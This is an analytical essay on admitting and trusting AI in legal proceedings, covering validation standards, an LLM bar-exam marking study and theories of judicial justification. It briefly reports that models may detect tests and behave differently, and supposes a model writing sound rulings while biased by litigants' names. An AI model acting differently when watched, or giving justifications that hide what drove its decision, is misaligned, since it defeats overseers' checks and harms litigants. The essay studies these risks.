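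Under the draft note that accompanies the rule, if nobody can explain a system, a court should in most cases find that the party hasn't shown it to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert show how developers trained the system and by establishing, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low. This is stricter than Peck's approach, which started from the error rate. The stricter approach makes sense for trials, because jurors can read an email that a classifier has found but have no comparable way to check a face match.

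Under the note, courts should also consider whether the validation took place in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand". For example, a face-matching program that wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons is excellent for checking one suspect against one photograph, but police who use it to search a database of a million people should expect about ten false matches. The size of the study also matters, because a program that makes no mistakes in 300 trials could still have a true error rate of up to about 1%.

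Validation is only part of what the draft requires. Other questions in the note are whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether someone can reproduce the output, whether independent evaluators have had access to the system, and whether the opponent has learned enough about how and why it works.

The committee didn't publish the revised draft for comment. It wanted AI experts to examine it first, at an October 2026 symposium that would also cover whether the rule is necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole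 project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

### Should validation license AI in general?

Some researchers would extend the reasoning behind document review to most uses of AI. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that knowledge of a model's mechanism is useful evidence, but consider it a fallacy to make that knowledge the decisive condition for using the model.

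The paper gives two main reasons. First, a model's ability varies between similar tasks, so permission should cover a specific use. In an experiment it cites, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on a complex managerial task those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Second, societies already license experts whose minds they can't inspect. Surgeons must pass exams and practise under supervision, they are monitored and liable for malpractice, and they can lose their licences, but nobody demands a theory of how they think. The paper also cites the 53-point gap from Basu and colleagues' triage study, but that figure is overstated.

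Konrad and colleagues set six conditions for a use of AI and score each as 1 if it is present and well documented, or 0 if not:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

Because VC (for "verification coverage") is the minimum, a single 0 blocks the use, however good the model is otherwise. Document review comes close to meeting all six:

| Condition | How document review can meet it |
|---|---|
| Permission covers a defined use | One set of documents in one lawsuit |
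| Someone can check the outputs | Lawyers read random samples |
| Someone watches for later failures | Lawyers draw new samples when new documents arrive |
| A named party is responsible | The lawyers who sign the discovery responses |
| Affected people can object | The other side can point to gaps |
| Someone can withdraw permission | The judge can order a new search |

Few other uses do as well as document review. Konrad and colleagues rate five fields (medicine, credit, employment, autonomous vehicles and criminal justice), and each gets the lowest rating on at least one condition. Medicine gets it for monitoring, because the documents for only 62 of 692 AI devices approved in the US included a forward-looking study of performance after release. A company could exceed what its field requires, but if regulators applied the minimum rule strictly, they would probably have to suspend many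 systems now in use. The proposal is therefore more demanding than the slogan "validate, don't explain" suggests.

In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that explaining a complex model can be expensive or impossible, and that a poor explanation can make people trust bad advice. They classify systems by validity and explainability. They consider an explainable system that hasn't been validated suitable for experiments but not for high-stakes decisions. A valid but opaque system may be acceptable with safeguards such as tests before and after release, independent auditors, liability for harm and human oversight in sensitive uses. They warn that validation "must not become a justification for perpetuating opacity", and would still require explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant.

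### Where the argument is weakest

Validation requires known correct answers, and legal disputes are often about what the correct answers are. The property company can measure its recall to within a few percentage points and still use the wrong definition of relevance. Konrad and colleagues accept part of this objection. Where no plausible check exists, they would allow AI to support a responsible human but not to decide alone.

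A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test transcripts from real use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. They concede that looking inside a model may be the best way to detect hidden aims, but deny that this should be required in every case. Document review largely avoids the problem because the lawyers draw the elusion sample after the software has labelled everything, so its labels can't depend on which documents they will check. A hospital could get similar protection by auditing a random sample of past triage decisions, but a company that tests a model only before release does not.

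The comparison with human experts also has limits. Debevoise points out that a loan officer couldn't say exactly how much each factor weighed in a refusal either, and that the law requires only the main reasons. But a lawyer can question the officer under oath, and the officer's blind spots affect only one branch of one bank. If a thousand law firms use the same model to review documents, they may all miss the same kind of email, and switching from one to another won't help.

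Finally, an error rate describes a whole set of decisions. The tenants' case may depend on one of the 880 emails that the company missed, and they can't tell from the 91% figure whether it does. The judge can order another search if the tenants show that something is missing. A person who loses a case because of an AI system's conclusion may also be owed reasons, however low the system's error rate is.

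## Court decisions, where a correct result may need the right reasons

Experts usually supply the correct answers used to test an AI system on legal questions, but qualified lawyers sometimes disagree about those answers. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) examines how such disagreement affects the test.

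### Three examiners and 26 language models

The researchers held a mock Thai bar exam with three essay questions on partnership and company law. The candidates were 42 people preparing for the bar and eight language models. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote the questions and a model answer to each. The three examiners and 26 language models then independently marked the same 15 essays, which came from five candidates. All the markers worked from the question, the official marking rules, the model answer and the essay.

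The marking rules treat reasoning as part of a correct answer. A right conclusion with unusable reasoning earns at most 1 point out of 10, while a wrong conclusion with good reasoning earns 2 to 4. A right conclusion earns 5 or 6 points if the reasoning is acceptable, and 7 or 8 if it is good.

One question asked whether a company had to pay for a refrigerator. The answer depended on an exception in Section 1023/1 of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code, which protects people who deal with a company in good faith. Three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the exception. The marking rules don't specify how serious such an omission is, and the examiners disagreed about it:

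| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Examiner A thought an argument without the decisive section was worth almost nothing. Examiners B and C gave credit for the rest of the analysis. Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings consistent with the rules. The choice matters to a candidate because A's mark for the first essay is six points below B's, and the usual pass mark for three questions is 15 out of 30.

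The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Over all 15 essays, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three large models in the table (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro). Without the three disputed essays, the figures were 0.73 and 0.79. The models agreed more mainly because none of the three took A's side, so their higher alpha over all 15 essays doesn't show that they were more reliable markers.

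Most of the other models didn't either. Of all 26, 16 gave the disputed essays an average mark between 6 and 8, the range of B's and C's marks, and six more averaged within a point of that range. Three fell between A's marks and those of B and C. GPT-5.4 Nano was the closest to A, but it gave the first essay 5.5.

The models' marks leaned toward the majority view, though many were compromises. The three large models mostly gave 5.5 or 6, which are marks for acceptable but not good reasoning. The evidence is thin, with three disputed essays and one strict examiner, so it doesn't show how many Thai examiners share A's view. The models had to mark each essay in a single pass without first writing out their reasoning, and they might do better if they could.

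### How a test for agreement picks a side

A court service might choose a model to assess legal arguments by how close its marks are to the examiners' average. On the disputed essays, the averages are 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8. A model that gave the same marks as A would be off by 3.7 points on average, and one that matched B would be off by 1.6. The court service would therefore reject the stricter model, the one that matches A, even though a qualified examiner agrees with all its marks.

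A model that gave all three essays a 5 would be off by only 0.2 and would beat both, even though no examiner gave any of these essays a 5. Averaging the experts' scores can thus reward a position that none of them holds, while a majority vote would adopt the view of B and C.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that anyone who selects a model for its agreement with a panel will inherit the panel's majority reading. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the 26 models already leaned toward that reading, since nobody had selected them to match these examiners. Larger models were no closer to A than smaller ones, so the researchers doubt that scale alone will change this.

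The same thing could happen with the two readings of "send" in the deposit statute. Suppose two of three housing lawyers think posting the list within 30 days is enough, and the third thinks the list has to arrive by then. A model chosen for its agreement with the panel will side with every landlord whose list was posted on day 27 and arrived on day 32. It could score 100% when graded by the majority view, and the score wouldn't show that another reading exists. In court, the tenant's lawyer could argue for the other reading, and the judge would have to address it.

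The researchers suggest identifying the questions that the rules leave open before choosing a model, then reporting which interpretation each model uses. This would help a court service, but only with disagreements that someone has anticipated. A court also has no model answer. When the researchers withheld the model answer from the three large models, their alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.47, which means that much of their agreement depended on having it.

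### Getting to a decision in the right way

*Caveat Lector* (Mik, 2024) quotes US Chief Justice John Roberts, who compares legal decisions with line calls in tennis. Many tournaments have replaced line judges with cameras because the ball either hit the line or it didn't, but legal decisions, he writes, often involve grey areas that require human judgment. Mik argues that for many legal questions one can say only whether an answer is legally feasible, so verifying it requires the reasoning and sources behind it.

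Mik also quotes the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who writes that if there is no single right answer, what matters is "getting to any decision in the right way". Someone who believes that every case has one right answer could still say that the result matters most, and that sound reasoning matters because it makes the right result more likely. The quotation comes from the University of Oxford's *Analogies and Disanalogies Between Machine-Driven and Human-Driven Legal Judgement*, which compares text-based law with data-driven systems. Its abstract concludes that the analogies between them are weaker than the disanalogies.

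Linna and Linna (2025), in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a judge, unlike a legal scholar, has a duty to decide even when the law is unclear. They also hold that every step of the decision must be "justifiable and controllable", so that the parties, the appeal courts and the public can examine it. That includes steps that testing only the results would miss, such as deciding which version of a statute applies or who bears the burden of proof.

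But "the right way" can mean either that proper considerations actually led to the decision, or that the court can give good reasons for the decision, whatever led to it. An AI system might meet the second standard without meeting the first.

### What moved the decider, and what makes the decision right

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative or justifying reasons, which make the act right. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the difference with a man who gives blood to find out whether he has caught a disease, because he finds this easier than seeing his doctor. His wish to know explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to a doctor without putting patients at risk.

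Two of these authors, Babic and Cohen (2023), had earlier argued against legally requiring explanations of black-box models in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. They describe the explanations that current methods produce as after the fact, not unique and "insincere-by-design". They argue that these explanations often don't help people decide what to do next, don't reveal the actual reasons for a decision, and don't provide a basis for blame, which usually depends on why someone acted.

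The charges are strongest against methods such as LIME, which explain a simplified copy of the model. Even if the copy would have approved the loan at a higher income, the real model might still have refused it. The first charge is weaker against a what-if statement that someone has checked on the real model, but even a true statement doesn't show the court why income should matter.

In the 2026 paper, Babic and colleagues propose asking for justifications instead, and compare this with an appeal. An American appeals court generally accepts the facts found at trial and checks the trial judge's legal reasoning for errors. It doesn't try to find out whether the judge, perhaps a former prosecutor, was motivated by sympathy for the police. Similarly, when a judge decides whether "navigable waters" in a statute includes wetlands, the strength of the argument for either reading doesn't depend on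 whether the judge wants to protect wetlands.

They conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials had shown that it was effective. Understanding is also not enough for trust. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent program for allocating donated organs that anyone would trust less after understanding it, because it lowers a patient's chances if the patient drives a red sports car.

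Two conditions limit this conclusion. The body of the paper requires a model to be reliable as well as justifiable, so justification doesn't replace validation. The paper also argues that people should generally write the justifications, because choosing between competing values is a moral task. The argument therefore doesn't support letting a language model decide a case and then write the judgment. It fits better with a judge who adopts a model's suggestion only after finding sufficient legal reasons for it.

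### Why a good justification can hide a bad reason

A justification written after the decision may leave out what drove it. Babic and colleagues concede that people can produce false justifications, but argue that a stated reason at least gives others something to challenge.

How much protection this provides depends on the case. If the landlord sent the list after 44 days and the limit is 30, the deadline decides the case. A judge who dislikes landlords would reach the same result as one who doesn't, so checking the reasons is enough to check the decision. In a close case, good lawyers could write a sound judgment for either side, so the reasons no longer determine the result, and something else, such as the judge's dislike of landlords, may do so.

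Suppose a court uses a model to draft rulings on whether a landlord's deductions were "reasonable". In 200 similar close cases, half the tenants have foreign-sounding names. The model finds for 70 of the 100 tenants with local names but only 40 of the others, and it writes a sound judgment every time. An appeal court that reads any one of these judgments will find no error. The bias appears only when someone compares many cases, or changes the name in one case and runs the model again, as researchers did with the robbery victim's occupation.

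This is a serious problem for the view that good reasons are enough, because we learn least about a decision from its justification when the case has no single right answer. Babic and colleagues partly answer it with their example of a hospital that treats the sickest patients first, where they would also look at who gets treated. If black patients were refused four times as often as white ones, they would want to know whether the hospital was failing to recognise how sick those patients were. This kind of justification requires statistics on many decisions, which a well-written judgment in one case can't provide.

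The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports on experiments by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, who found that an AI judge can "be talked into a verdict", "sometimes to a striking degree". A good judge is open to persuasion, but if a model sides with whoever has the better-written brief, its judgment will probably repeat that brief's arguments without mentioning the quality of the writing.

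Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, go further. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law:

- It leads to better decisions, because a judge who has to write down reasons works more slowly and carefully.
- It gives the losing side something to contest.
- It treats both the judge and the parties as people who can reason.
- It strengthens the court's authority by making its decisions easier to accept.

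They argue that explanations written by machines for the people affected serve only the last purpose well. The duty has no human decision-maker to restrain, and an explanation that makes people accept a decision without improving it can be used to manipulate them. In their view, a right to an explanation could therefore sometimes do people more harm than good.

The first part of this argument applies to a system that decides alone. If a judge uses a model for research but still has to write the judgment, the duty to give reasons restrains the judge as before, unless the judge signs the model's draft. The argument also predates models that routinely write out their reasoning before they answer, and this written reasoning can affect the answer.

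### When the law insists on the original reasons

Courts don't always accept a better reason that turns up later. Babic and Cohen cite *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a court can uphold a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. Suppose a housing agency orders a landlord to return a deposit because the list was late, but the list was in fact on time. The court can't uphold the order on the ground that the carpet was already worn out. The agency would have to consider that ground itself.

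The rule is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the quality of the reasons counts, since the worn carpet might be an excellent reason. But a court can apply the rule without knowing what officials privately thought, by looking at the grounds the agency recorded at the time.

An AI pipeline could meet a similar requirement if it stored its trace when it made the decision. The line "list sent 14 April" would then be fixed before anyone appealed, and it would be possible to show that the rule program had used it. A paragraph that a language model wrote after the appeal arrived would be a new justification, however convincing.

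Babic and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the comparison with appeals has an exception. If someone showed that the trial judge had taken a bribe, the appeals court would want to know, however good the written reasons were. Motives matter once there is evidence of an improper one, so the practical question for AI is how anyone would find such evidence.

### Are human judges any easier to understand?

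Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, defend what they call the universal inscrutability argument. Since human and artificial deciders are both opaque, they see no reason to demand more explanation from an AI system than the law already demands from officials. They focus on the quality of the justifying reasons, so an AI system's lack of motives makes no difference if it can produce reasons as good as those of humans.

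Slosser and Olsen add that the institution's reasons matter legally, not those of the individual official. An official who explains a refusal has to show how it follows from the rules, not what they felt. Slosser and Olsen regard people's tendency to make up flattering accounts of their own decisions as a major reason why the law requires decisions to be explained and open to review.

They are replying to the legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who argue that administrative law is concerned with the factors that the decision-maker "actually considered", and that the law never required a description of the brain. Sarid and Ben-Zvi write that humans are not black boxes in this respect, because people commonly ask each other for their reasons, accept the answers as informative and scrutinise the decision on that basis.

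Slosser and Olsen are right that it would be odd to accept a judge's written reasons and reject identical ones merely because a machine wrote them. But people have more evidence about a judge than the written reasons. They know roughly how other people think, which helps them guess when a stated reason is a pretext. They have much less experience with language models, which can write a fluent argument for a conclusion they reached in a quite different way.

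The comparison also overlooks how much easier a model is to test than a judge. Testers can run a model on the same case thousands of times, changing one fact each time, to find out which facts affect the result, whereas nobody can make a judge forget a case and decide it again with a different tenant. An AI system's internal workings may be as opaque as a judge's, but being able to test it this way weakens the case for demanding a complete account of its mechanism. It also makes the opacity of judges a weaker excuse for a court that uses such a system without testing it.

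### Explanations that make people trust a ruling

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin studied how explanations affect people who lose a case. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026, they asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants gave their answers on seven-point scales:

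| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

These effects are large, though average confidence was close to the middle of the scale even with an explanation. The researchers attribute the effects to a sense of fair procedure. Feeling respected was the most important part of that sense and accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

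In earlier experiments, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia similarly found that people regard AI judges as less fair than human ones, but that the gap narrows if the AI judge holds a hearing or gives decisions that are easier to interpret (*Having Your Day in Robot Court*).

None of this shows that the explanations were faithful. Trust rose in the Dublin study even though the ruling was imaginary and there was no real decision for an explanation to describe. A court that gave people a courteous but false account of its system might also gain their trust. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues warn that explanations can strengthen a court's authority whether or not the court deserves it.

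Fewer appeals aren't necessarily an improvement. An explanation that persuades people to drop hopeless appeals saves everyone time and money, but if it also discourages people whose cases the court got wrong, more mistakes will stand. A better experiment would give some participants a ruling that contains an error and an explanation that reveals it. If the explanation helps people protect their rights, these participants should become more likely to appeal.

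*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025), which examines litigants' right to an explanation when courts use AI, argues that being able to contest a decision both helps correct errors and respects people's dignity. The Dublin results mainly concern dignity. Explanations can make people feel respected without helping them find a mistake, but that feeling probably won't last if they later discover that the explanation was invented.

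### Judges with a chatbot on their computers

Judges already use these tools. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reports that judges in His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the courts of England and Wales, now have access to Microsoft Copilot. Recent judicial guidance supports its use, and senior judges have publicly endorsed generative AI for judicial work. The government hopes that AI will make justice "swifter, fairer, and more accessible", and large backlogs give it good reason to try.

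An AI assistant's effect on a judgment depends on which stage of the judge's work it takes over. If it summarises 300 pages of evidence, the judge can still choose between two readings of the statute, but may never see a fact the summary left out. If it drafts the reasons after the judge has decided, it may supply a better argument than the one the judge had in mind. In either case, a litigant can't tell from the judgment that AI was used. A useful disclosure would therefore name the stage and include what the assistant produced, since "the court used AI" gives a litigant nothing to contest.

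Linna and Linna see two good uses for AI in courts at present: assisting with large numbers of simple, repetitive cases, and acting as a "sparring partner" for experts in complex ones. The Thai results suggest that a model asked which of two readings is better will probably favour the more common one, so a judge who wants to test that reading would do better to ask for the strongest argument against it, and to read the model's reasons as well as its conclusion. On the disputed essays, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all pointed out the missing Section 1023/1 in every written comment. Their marks were far from Examiner A's, but their comments contained the fact A's reading was based on.
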